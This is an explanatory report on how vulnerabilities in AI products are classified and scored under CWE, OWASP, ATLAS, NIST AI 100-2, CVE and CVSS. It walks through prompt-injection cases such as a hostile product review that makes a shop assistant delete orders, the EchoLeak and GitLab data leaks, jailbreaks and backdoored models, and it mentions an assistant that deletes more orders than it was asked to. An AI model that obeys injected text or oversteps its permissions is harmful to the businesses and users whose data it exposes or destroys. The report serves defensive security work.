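Many of the scanner's reports included a patch, and a few of the patches were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still open. Maintainers also have to review patches. curl saw a steep rise in changes made with AI help, some of which the contributors didn't seem to understand, and in October it limited everyone to two open proposals at a time.

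### What AI developers can do

At a conference in April, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA called for AI companies to be better represented in the CVE Program. An official at ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, told Infosecurity Magazine that he would welcome them as CNAs. Making them CNAs could shorten waits like rclone's, since a company such as Anthropic could assign CVE numbers to the flaws it finds. It would do little to help the maintainers who have to check those flaws, and a maker that is a CNA would still be the first to decide how to handle flaws in its own product. It might also produce more disputed records if AI companies apply the same low threshold that Anthropic's scanner did with curl.

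How a developer delivers its findings may matter more. Anthropic's scanning service covers projects that have asked to join, which avoids unwanted reports, but curl's 45 findings came in one automated email. Stenberg turned them into separate public issues over several days to spare his colleagues. His guide asks reporters with several findings to check first how the project wants to receive them. Under a different arrangement in June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, probably using OpenAI's models. This produced 22 issues, one of which the project was treating as a vulnerability at the time, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June. That share was not much higher than the automated scan's, though the engineer may not have claimed that all 22 were security problems. Stenberg may reconsider curl's membership of Anthropic's service if its findings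 remain so minor.

### Shared systems for fixing flaws

In July 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of vulnerabilities and get the flaws patched quickly. It is meant to lead to a central clearinghouse for reports about open-source software and critical infrastructure, with CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies taking part. If most researchers sent their findings there, its staff could merge duplicates before maintainers saw them, which would address Torvalds's complaint. But a central store of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, and more people would have to keep each flaw secret.

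Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five industry initiatives that began within about two months. They differ in whom they serve first. Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat back with $5 billion, repairs the versions of open-source software that its business customers run and coordinates the fixes with the original projects. Athena, led by the software company Chainguard, privately patches flaws that its members report and gives members the repaired versions before the flaws become public. The Linux Foundation's Akrites is meant to serve maintainers, with a shared response team and a standard disclosure process. Financial companies and the chipmaker Nvidia have started two more.

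Private repairs protect members sooner, but everyone else remains exposed until the public fix appears. Anyone who compares the repaired version with the old one can also find the flaw, so Athena's approach depends on members keeping the repaired version private. If two banks report the same flaw to different coalitions, the maintainers may receive it twice unless the coalitions share their lists. Akrites aims to collect findings from the other initiatives partly to avoid such duplicates.

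The evidence that these systems help comes mainly from the organisations that run them. Chainguard's chief executive said in early July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them of high or critical severity, less than a month after its launch. Outside firms needed about half a year to check 6,376 of Anthropic's candidates, so many of Athena's 40,000 were probably still unconfirmed. The number also doesn't show how many fixes reached the public versions of the software, where most users would benefit.

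## Which schemes classify these flaws, and how do they differ?

The main schemes classify different things. CWE lists kinds of software mistakes, and the lists from OWASP, a non-profit for software security, rank risks to an application. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques, while NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, access and timing. The same flaw can have a correct label in every scheme, and counts made with one scheme don't convert into counts for another. For model-written code, the CWE number is usually the most useful label, though it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the code. Studies of model-written code have mostly found familiar mistakes.

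### CWE: mistakes in software

MITRE arranges CWE as a tree. The top level has a few very general entries called pillars, such as the failure to make special characters harmless. The levels below are classes, bases and variants, which are progressively more specific. SQL injection is a base, while a variant may apply to only one programming language. MITRE asks analysts to label a vulnerability with its underlying mistake. It prefers bases and variants because more general entries give programmers little idea of how to fix the flaw.

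The current edition, version 5.0, appeared on 28 October 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE's *CWE VIEW* on AI products, a selection that MITRE published in April, has 17 of them. Thirteen are ordinary mistakes that also occur in software without AI, such as path traversal. The other four are specific to AI. One of these, CWE-1039, concerns systems that recognise images or sounds and that an attacker can fool with altered input. The remaining three concern generative models:

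| Entry | Mistake | Added | Use in vulnerability records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426 | The program doesn't check a model's output well enough | July 2024 | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427 | The program builds prompts in a way that keeps the model from telling outside text from the developer's instructions | November 2024 | Allowed |
| CWE-1434 | The model runs with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected answers | September 2025 | Allowed |

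MITRE's working group on AI wrote CWE-1426 in about two months, intending to improve it after publication. MITRE's *CWE-1426* advises against using the entry for real vulnerabilities because it may change and people often misread it. The entry covers only missing checks on a model's output, and another entry usually describes the flaw more precisely. MITRE recommends CWE-94 (code injection) if a program runs the output as code, and CWE-116 if the program should have converted special characters before displaying the output. For most prompt injections, it recommends CWE-77 (command injection).

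According to MITRE, many flaws that people report as prompt injection resemble second-order SQL injection. In that older attack, someone saves hostile text in a database, and another part of the program later builds a query from it. A hostile review in the web shop similarly passes through the model before it causes harm. In the older attack, though, the stored text reaches the query unchanged, so the programmer can pass it as a parameter, whereas a model may write a harmful query that contains none of the attacker's words.

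CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the list kept by Luxembourg's computer security centre, dates the first proposals for a prompt injection entry to March and August 2023. MITRE (2024) released the edition containing the entry, CWE-1427, on 19 November 2024. MITRE files it under command injection, but the comparison is imperfect because prompts have no equivalent of a parameterised query. Nearly every program that puts outside text into a prompt therefore has this weakness to some degree.

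CWE-1427 is also unusual because the weakness can get better or worse without any change to the program's own code. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, another copy of the entry, recommends repeating the tests whenever a product gets a new model or a model gets new weights.

CWE-1434 covers settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The entry's example is a coding assistant with its temperature set to 1.5 instead of the default 1, which makes it more likely to recommend packages that don't exist. MITRE suggests a temperature of 0.2 and an independent check of every package, but says some invented names will remain, as they did in the experiments by Spracklen and colleagues, which the entry cites. If an assistant with sensible settings invents a package name, the flaw doesn't fit CWE-1434, and the AI view has no closer entry.

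When MITRE added CWE-1434, it knew of no CVE record that was a clear example. It suggests that reports may describe the damage, such as code execution, and overlook the setting that led to it.

Version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses, but MITRE's comparison of the two editions shows that the AI-specific group has the same members, so none of the 16 belongs to it. The new edition does have fields that may help with AI flaws. MITRE can now record the stage of an AI product's development, such as fine-tuning, at which a mistake arises or a developer can prevent it, and can mark two entries as overlapping.

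In April, MITRE's AI view did not include SQL injection. Yet seven of the 41 vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues traced to attacks through a model arose because a program ran database queries the model had generated. MITRE may have added SQL injection in version 5.0, when it changed the membership of the view's general group.

### OWASP: risks to an application

OWASP's Top 10 lists show developers and managers which risks to prioritize. For the first Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in 2023, contributors proposed 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten. The order therefore reflects expert opinion, not how often each threat has occurred.

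MITRE's Top 25 of dangerous weaknesses instead ranks weaknesses by how often they occur in CVE records and how severe those flaws are on average. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that the 2025 list drew on 39,080 CVE records, with cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second.

OWASP's second edition for LLM applications has the year 2025 in its name but came out in November 2024. It changed several names and positions:

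| Risk | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text steers the model | 1, Prompt Injection | 1, Prompt Injection |
| A program uses output unchecked | 2, Insecure Output Handling | 5, Improper Output Handling |
| The model reveals confidential data | 6, Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Packages, models or data from others are unsafe | 5, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3, Supply Chain |
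| The model has more power than it needs | 8, Excessive Agency | 6, Excessive Agency |
| People trust false output | 9, Overreliance | 9, Misinformation |

Unchecked output fell from second to fifth place partly because concern about leaks and suppliers grew, so its lower rank is not evidence that it became rarer. The reordering also makes an OWASP number ambiguous without the year. For example, MITRE's page on CWE-1426 cites "LLM02: Insecure Output Handling", but in the 2025 edition LLM02 is the disclosure of sensitive information.

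Misinformation is the entry in OWASP's list that comes closest to covering code that a model writes. Its examples include an assistant that recommends insecure code or packages that don't exist. OWASP treats this as a problem of misplaced trust, so the same entry covers both a false medical claim and an SQL injection.

A 2026 edition followed. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP's project, reports that OWASP mapped the ten risks to nine outside schemes, including ATLAS, and that the risks increasingly overlap. For example, false output and poisoned training data can both contribute to business disruption.

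OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, for systems that plan and act in several steps. It begins with Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation, in which the agent uses a permitted tool harmfully. Other entries cover stolen or excessive privileges, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. The list describes how an agent went wrong in more detail than the single heading of Excessive Agency, but it has no entry for web pages that display a chatbot's answer unsafely.

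### ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2: attacks

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both consist of tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into the system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it. Analysts describe an incident as a series of techniques, which helps defenders decide where they could have detected or interrupted it.

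According to AI Security Platform (2026), a website that summarises security news, ATLAS had 84 techniques in 16 tactics in February 2026. Recent additions include publishing a poisoned tool for AI agents. The most relevant technique for LLM applications is prompt injection, which ATLAS divides into direct and indirect forms. Another relevant technique is using an agent's tools for the attacker's purposes.

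ATLAS also describes slopsquatting more precisely than CWE. It has one technique for discovering what a model invents and another, Publish Hallucinated Entities, for registering the invented name. But it has no technique for running a generated query unchecked, because ATLAS covers attackers' actions and the shop's programmer ran the query.

NIST AI 100-2 is a report by the US standards institute on attacks against machine learning. The March 2025 edition, which replaced one from January 2024, separates predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones. It divides attacks on generative systems into supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

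The report then describes an attack by several attributes, including its timing, the attacker's access and the attacker's goal. An attack may happen while a developer trains the model or after people have started using it. The attacker may, for example, control training data, have permission to send questions, or control a document the model will read. The goal may be to make a system unavailable, make it behave wrongly, extract private data, or get a generative model to produce something its developer has forbidden.

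### One attack under every scheme

Suppose that the hostile kettle review makes the web shop's sales assistant run a query that deletes orders. An analyst could classify the incident as follows:

| Scheme | Labels | What a reader learns | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-89 (SQL injection), CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges) | Which mistakes to repair | That a model wrote the query and a review prompted it |
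| OWASP for LLM applications, 2025 | Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling, Excessive Agency | Which risks the shop had not controlled | That the output went to a database |
| OWASP for agentic applications | Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | That an outsider redirected the assistant and its tools | Which check was missing |
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then use of the agent's tool | What the attacker did, in order | Why the database accepted the query |
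| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection in a system already in use, through content the model reads | What access the attacker needed | What the program did with the output |

The CWE labels are open to argument. For CWE-1426, MITRE points to code injection when another component executes the output, as a database does with SQL. CWE-89 is a better choice here because it is more specific. An analyst could also add CWE-1427 because the program mixed the review into the prompt. A CVE record can list several CWE numbers, but a reader then has to work out which mistake to repair first. In this case it is the missing restriction on queries, because with that restriction the database would be safe even if the model followed the instructions in the review.

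The goal in the NIST scheme depends on the attacker's instructions. Deleting orders could count as making the system unavailable or making it behave wrongly. If the review asked for all customers' addresses, the goal would be to extract private data. The program and the repairs would be the same in every case. If a tester finds the flaw before anyone attacks, the ATLAS and NIST labels can describe only a possible attack, while the CWE label already applies.

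Other events in the shop fit some schemes and not others:

| Event | CWE | OWASP for LLM applications, 2025 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer ships a search function in which the model joined strings | CWE-89 | Misinformation | None |
| An employee asks the assistant to delete test orders, and it deletes all orders from March | CWE-250, possibly CWE-1426 | Excessive Agency | None |
| An attacker publishes malware under a package name that the model invented | No specific entry in the AI view | Misinformation, Supply Chain | Publish Hallucinated Entities |

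ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 do not cover the accidental deletion because it has no attacker, although the shop loses the same orders as in a deliberate attack. A team that tracked incidents only with those two schemes would miss it. The two schemes also do not cover the faulty search function, because anyone who exploits it is attacking an ordinary web program, not a model.

### Do analysts choose the same labels?

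A label is useful for statistics only if different people would choose the same one, and published CVE records show that this is difficult for AI flaws. In July 2026, GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a European vulnerability database, listed three records with CWE-1426, although MITRE discourages that label. One of them, CVE-2025-62453, concerns GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. A search for CWE-1426 would therefore find three flaws in output handling, although Ma and colleagues had found dozens in open-source AI software alone.

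A flaw in the workplace chat program Mattermost (CVE-2025-31363) also received the label CWE-1426. According to GCVE, Mattermost did not restrict which domains the model could contact, so a user could inject a prompt into the tool for the task tracker Jira and extract data from servers that the victim could reach. CWE-1426 is defensible because the program accepted an address from the model without checking it. CWE-918 (server-side request forgery) describes the missing restriction more exactly, and another analyst might choose CWE-1427 because the attack began with an injected prompt.

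MITRE's own guidance can also cause disagreement. In April 2025, its page on CWE-1426 still recommended CWE-77 for most prompt injections, although CWE-1427, which lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name, had existed for five months. If one analyst labels ten prompt injections CWE-77 and another labels them all CWE-1427, their exact agreement is 0%. Yet they agree about the kind of mistake, because one entry is directly under the other in the CWE tree. A fair study of agreement would have to give credit for such near misses, but none when one analyst chooses CWE-918 and the other CWE-1427, because they disagree about the cause.

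Labelling problems also occur outside AI. In a May 2026 podcast, CWE's leaders named overly broad and discouraged entries as common errors in CVE records, and advised analysts to describe the underlying mistake instead of the damage. They also said that for the 2025 Top 25 they had stopped converting every label into a smaller standard set, which may partly explain why SQL injection rose from third to second place that year. If the list shifted after coding agents became common, it would be equally hard to attribute the shift to the agents.

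Researchers who label flaws themselves can avoid some of these problems by allowing several labels per flaw, as Shifat and colleagues did. Labelers then don't have to choose between two labels that both fit, but the shares for different labels can't be added together.

Tables that link one scheme to another do not solve the problem either, because a single OWASP risk usually corresponds to many CWE entries. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* on the general OWASP Top Ten, for example, groups weaknesses under a 2025 draft of that list, which covers ordinary web applications. Of the 41 vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues collected, 34 involved running, displaying, parsing or forwarding a model's output unsafely. All 34 would fit OWASP's Improper Output Handling, but CWE separates them into code injection, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and others, and the total does not show how many belong to each.

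Converting in the other direction fails because most SQL injections (CWE-89) in CVE records have nothing to do with a language model. Counting them therefore doesn't show how many LLM applications have output flaws.

MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in its D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, does not link CWE-1426 to any attack technique or defence. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI exploit roundup Q1 2026 agent security taxonomy* (2026) reports that OWASP filed every incident in its review of early 2026 under two of its frameworks. One incident was GrafanaGhost, in which an outsider's text could make the AI features of the monitoring program Grafana leak data.

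### How researchers categorise flaws in generated code

Schemes for classifying attacks are little use for the code that models write, so most researchers use MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) instead. Many start with its categories and look for examples, which limits what they can discover.

Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, took the 82 CWE entries that apply to C and the 86 that apply to C++, merged the overlapping ones, and wrote 84 prompts with help from GPT-3.5 and Gemini. For example, the prompt for CWE-14 asks for a program that stores a password in memory and clears it after use. The obvious solution can leave the password in memory, because the program never reads that memory again and the compiler may therefore remove the clearing step.

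Shahid and colleagues had ten models answer every prompt twice, once as a general assistant and once with an instruction to write secure code, and checked the 1,680 answers with three scanners. The prompts cover known mistakes in C and C++ well, but none were designed to elicit mistakes outside MITRE's list.

Schreiber and Tippe used CodeQL to scan code that people had already published, and it reported 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types. CodeQL's rules covered only 123 CWE types for Python and 170 each for JavaScript and TypeScript, so it could not have reported any others. The researchers also chose a set of rules that includes maintainability checks, so some of the 77 types may have little to do with security. CodeQL assigned the labels without human coders, so they are repeatable but not necessarily right.

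Finding new categories requires people to read the flaws without a fixed list. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues did this in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), which covers bugs in general and not only security flaws. They sorted 333 bugs from code written by three early models into ten patterns. Some are familiar from human programmers, such as forgetting an unusual case, while others are more characteristic of models, such as using an object that doesn't exist or following an example in the request too literally.

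Tambon and colleagues then surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers about the patterns. The survey tests whether people recognise the patterns from experience, but not whether two people would assign the same bug to the same pattern.

A new kind of bug is not always a new kind of vulnerability. Code that calls a nonexistent function normally fails, and the programmer notices. It becomes a security problem when an attacker can supply what is missing, for example by publishing a package under a name the model invented. Otherwise, the evidence suggests that models make familiar mistakes at different rates than people do. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding mistake in their advisories. In Kraishan's comparison, passwords in the code were less common in agents' pull requests than in people's. In its notes on the AI view, MITRE likewise says that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities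 involve weaknesses found in most kinds of software. However, a study that only counts existing categories can't rule out new ones, and scanners are poor at detecting missing permission checks, which are a common mistake in models' code.

### Who wrote the code and who found the flaw

The flaw in the shop's search function is CWE-89 (SQL injection) whether a person or a coding agent wrote it. This is deliberate. According to MITRE's notes, most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data that shaped a model. The new fields for stages of AI development cover how developers build AI products, so they don't record whether an AI product wrote someone else's code.

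Information about who found a flaw fits better in its CVE record than in its CWE number. The record has an optional credit field where the CNA can enter names and their roles, such as finder, reporter or developer of the fix. Another role, "tool", is for tools that helped find the vulnerability. A CNA could therefore credit Calif's researchers as the finders of the Java flaw and the OpenAI model as their tool.

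Even when a CNA fills in the field, the entry doesn't show how much of the work the tool did. A model that found the flaw unaided and one that only checked a researcher's suspicion would have the same entry. The names are free text, so "Claude", "Claude Mythos Preview" and "Anthropic" would all need separate searches. Credits are optional, so an empty field doesn't show that no tool was involved.

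The record's credit field has no role for whoever introduced the flaw. The prose description can mention that a model wrote the code, but the format has no standard place for that information, so Georgia Tech's tracker has to rely on the signatures that AI tools leave on commits.

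## Does a model's bad behaviour count as a vulnerability, and how is its severity scored?

A product that leaks email after reading a hostile message can get a CVE identifier, and several have. A model usually can't get one because users can persuade it to give forbidden answers, or because it often writes insecure code, although each product that ships the code can. CVSS can score the email leak, but it has no field for how often an attack works, and it gives most forbidden answers a score of zero. Researchers have proposed separate reports for flaws in models, but no database of such flaws has the standing of the CVE list.

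### Three cases

GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss bugs, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private entry from a project's bug list. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) reproduces the record for this flaw, CVE-2024-3303, which looks like any other vulnerability record. It has a weakness type, CWE-1427, and a range of affected versions that ends with releases such as 17.6.5, so an administrator can compare version numbers to see whether an installation is exposed. EchoLeak, the leak through Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the same kind of flaw.

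Now suppose a visitor jailbreaks the web shop's assistant, getting it to give instructions that the model's developer trained it to refuse. The visitor sees nobody else's data and changes nothing in the shop. The shop can filter answers or change models, but only the developer can make the model refuse more reliably.

In the remaining case, a model often writes search functions that join strings. Nobody attacks the model, only the shops that shipped the function.

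| Case | CVE identifier | Who repairs it | What "fixed" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product leaks mail | Yes, for the product | The product's maker | The data can't leave, whatever the model writes |
| Model gives forbidden answers | Usually none | The model's developer | The model complies less often |
| Model writes insecure code | One for each vulnerable product | Each product's maintainers | The faulty line is gone, but the model may write it again |

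When a system's answers vary, checking a repair takes many attempts. If an attack works in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing no success. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, she needs 299 failures in a row, and that result covers only one wording of the attack. The maker of a mail assistant can avoid this problem by blocking the program from contacting outside addresses, because one test can check whether the block works.

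### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program has no separate eligibility rules for AI. According to its *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024), the program made its rules technology-neutral so that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) could assign identifiers for flaws in cloud services and AI. The current rules forbid CNAs from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses AI.

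The ordinary definition of a vulnerability therefore applies, which covers exploitable weaknesses and also "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. On a broad reading, that includes a jailbreak, since a ban on certain answers is a kind of policy. But the CVE Program tells CNAs to count behaviour only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. They also should not count a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

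The rules don't mention jailbreaks, but training a model to refuse requests fits the description of an imperfect safeguard. A researcher who finds one prompt that defeats every refusal could still argue that the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective. If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem.

People who know these rules well have disagreed about how to apply them. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of its AI Working Group's members on which cases deserve an identifier. The group published a post on the subject that February, but the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, later noted that it had drawn very little feedback. By October the group had drafted a playbook on prompt injection and on bugs in how programs load model files. According to the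 Board's minutes, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

### What AI companies accept

NVIDIA, which makes chips and AI software, takes a strict version of the same position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It proposes two questions for any suggested CVE in a model: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because attackers with unrestricted access can extract data from any model or trick it. It allows one possible exception, a model deliberately trained to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, because users can identify that particular file and stop using it.

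However, models differ in how easily outsiders can steer them, as the tests on the concert ticket site showed. A company choosing a model would want to know this, and would learn more from a published test result than from a CVE record, which marks versions as affected or unaffected and has no field for how often attacks succeed.

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, invented answers and bypasses of its content policies (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. A leak like ShadowLeak, which ran on OpenAI's servers, would therefore probably get no identifier today. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a similar leak, even though it fixed the flaw on its own servers. Whether a leak appears in the public count can therefore depend on the company's policy.

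OpenAI runs a second reward programme, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, for problems that may not be security vulnerabilities, such as text from an outsider that reliably hijacks a user's agent. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, staff may move reports between the safety and security programmes, so researchers don't have to settle the classification first.

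OpenAI's safety programme also excludes most jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company's example of an excluded jailbreak, one that only makes a model use rude language. OpenAI does pay for some dangerous jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions. Google's reward programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, similarly pays for attacks that make a product take unauthorised actions, but not for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text.

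### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that comparing the two, as MITRE does, is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently. A language model doesn't separate the two, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking which parts of the input are data, but David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

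David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by adding the missing check on who is asking, but can only reduce how likely a model is to be confused and how much harm results. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. He also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's kettle review could then look up prices but not issue refunds. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

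The opposing view is that a product that gives a model too much authority is vulnerable in the ordinary sense. If a reviewer can make the shop's assistant delete orders, the shop gave the assistant a power it didn't need, and that mistake has a CWE number and a known fix. MITRE's staff add in CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* that the distinction between control and data may matter less than AI researchers suppose, since CWE classifies insecure behaviour whatever its source.

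Both sides recommend nearly the same design, so the dispute matters most for deciding whose flaw it is. Under the CVE rules, vulnerable products get separate identifiers if a secure way of using the model exists, and share one if it doesn't. David C holds that a product can limit the damage from prompt injection by design, which is a reason to give each carelessly designed product its own identifier, even though he also claims that prompt injection can't be eliminated. An assistant that must read mail from strangers and search private documents is harder to judge, because removing either ability would make it much less useful. When a CNA is uncertain whether a secure way exists, the rules recommend separate identifiers.

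### Scoring EchoLeak with CVSS

The formula for CVSS version 3.1 shows how Microsoft and NVD could rate EchoLeak as differently as 9.3 and 7.5. A scorer answers eight questions, and each answer has a fixed weight or changes the formula. These answers reproduce Microsoft's score:

| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| Does the attack need special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
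| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Must a victim do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | Changes the formula |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | Low | 0.22 |
| How much availability is lost? | None | 0 |

The first four weights measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure the harm:

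```
ease   = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85               = 3.89
loss   = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)          = 0.657
impact = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)^15 = 4.72
score  = 1.08 × (ease + impact)                         = 9.29
```

CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3. If the scorer decides that the harm stays within one component and that the attacker only reads data, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The factor of 1.08 then doesn't apply, so the total is 7.48, which rounds up to NVD's 7.5. The shop's search box got the same score when it worked without a login.

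Most of the gap comes from the question about the vulnerable component. With Microsoft's answer to that question but no loss of integrity, the score is 8.6. Scorers have to decide whether Copilot and the mailbox it searches are one system or two, and their decision changes the score by 1.1 points. CVSS 4.0 replaces this question with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems, so readers can at least see which view the scorer took.

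### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. The closest is the question about special conditions, which has only two answers in version 3.1. If a scorer counted the variation in the model's answers as a special condition for EchoLeak, its score would fall from 9.3 to 7.5. A low success rate may offer little protection, though. If a hostile email works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 50 has a 92% chance that at least one works. The rate matters more if failed attempts cost money or alert the victim.

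The harm also depends on what a business connects to the model. Suppose an online shop's assistant reads product reviews, which anyone can post, and an attack hidden in a kettle review starts when a shopper asks the assistant a question. If the assistant can only describe products, the worst result is a false answer, and the score is 4.3. If it can read, change and delete every order, the same review scores 8.8. The maker of a framework that links models to tools has to choose one score for both shops. Under FIRST's guide, people who score software libraries should assume a reasonable worst case, which will overstate the danger for the first shop.

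Most jailbreaks score zero because CVSS measures harm to systems, and a jailbreak's harm falls on people elsewhere. A visitor who obtains forbidden instructions takes no protected data from the shop, changes nothing and interrupts nothing, so all three losses are zero. The prompt for which OpenAI offered $25,000 could also score zero.

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to add some of what CVSS leaves out. In version 0.5, a 2025 draft, the scorer gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten traits of an agent, such as its autonomy, use of tools and unpredictability. The scorer then averages the total with the CVSS score and applies a multiplier that lowers the result if nobody has exploited the flaw.

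Copilot searched mail and documents without supervision and gave varying answers, but it did not modify itself or work with other agents. If a scorer therefore gives these traits 5 out of 10, the average with the flaw's CVSS score of 9.3 is 7.15, which lowers the flaw from critical to high even before the multiplier. A trait score of 8 would give 8.65. The result can exceed the CVSS score only when the trait score is higher, so this draft lowers the ratings of many of the worst flaws it was meant to highlight. The rating for unpredictability describes the product in general and doesn't show how often a particular attack works.

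### Reports and databases for flaws in models

A jailbreak or a tendency to write insecure code may deserve a report even if it never gets a CVE identifier. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for reporting flaws in general-purpose models. Researchers would submit a standard report that includes how severe and how common the behaviour is. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

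This would suit the model that writes insecure search functions. A researcher could report the share of vulnerable functions over several hundred requests, and the developer could repeat the test on the next version. It would still be hard to say when the flaw was fixed, because someone has to choose an acceptable rate. Attackers could also exploit centrally distributed reports of unfixed flaws, and developers can't retract a model that people have already downloaded.

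*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) goes further and calls for a global AI vulnerability database, arguing that CVE, CWE and NVD were designed for static flaws in code. Two existing databases cover part of what it proposes. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts AI system failures by type and by the development stage at which they arise. The AI Incident Database collects cases, mostly from news reports, in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025.

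Neither the AI Incident Database nor AVID can replace the CVE list. The AI Incident Database is useful for studying what has gone wrong, but the news reports it collects seldom identify a model version, and a dangerous jailbreak that has harmed nobody may never appear in it. AVID can record such a jailbreak, but it is far smaller than the CVE list. Companies' patching tools look for CVE identifiers, and CNAs have duties and deadlines, whereas nobody has imposed any on AI developers for entries in these two databases. *No CVE No Problem*, a post by the security vendor Zafran, argues that the lack of comparable identifiers lengthens the time between discovering a flaw and fixing it.

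Counting the AI flaws that do have CVE identifiers is also laborious. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of several AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on AI itself.

### Less checking by the public databases

NIST decided in April 2026 to no longer score every record, which removes a useful second opinion on AI flaws. If EchoLeak were published today, readers might see only Microsoft's 9.3 and not the 7.5 that NVD's analysts would have given it. The maker's judgement now matters more in the cases where CVSS requires the most interpretation.

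The volume of reports makes a return to the old practice unlikely. At the RSAC security conference in early 2026, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that vulnerability reports at the company had risen 224% in three months and that the quality of CVEs had fallen, according to IT Brew (2026). In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-assisted discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that incomplete product names in CVE records cause false alarms because companies can't tell whether a flaw affects their software. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that growth shouldn't be treated as a catastrophe, since CVE exists to name flaws and only a small share need urgent action. The forum produced no clear consensus on broader changes.

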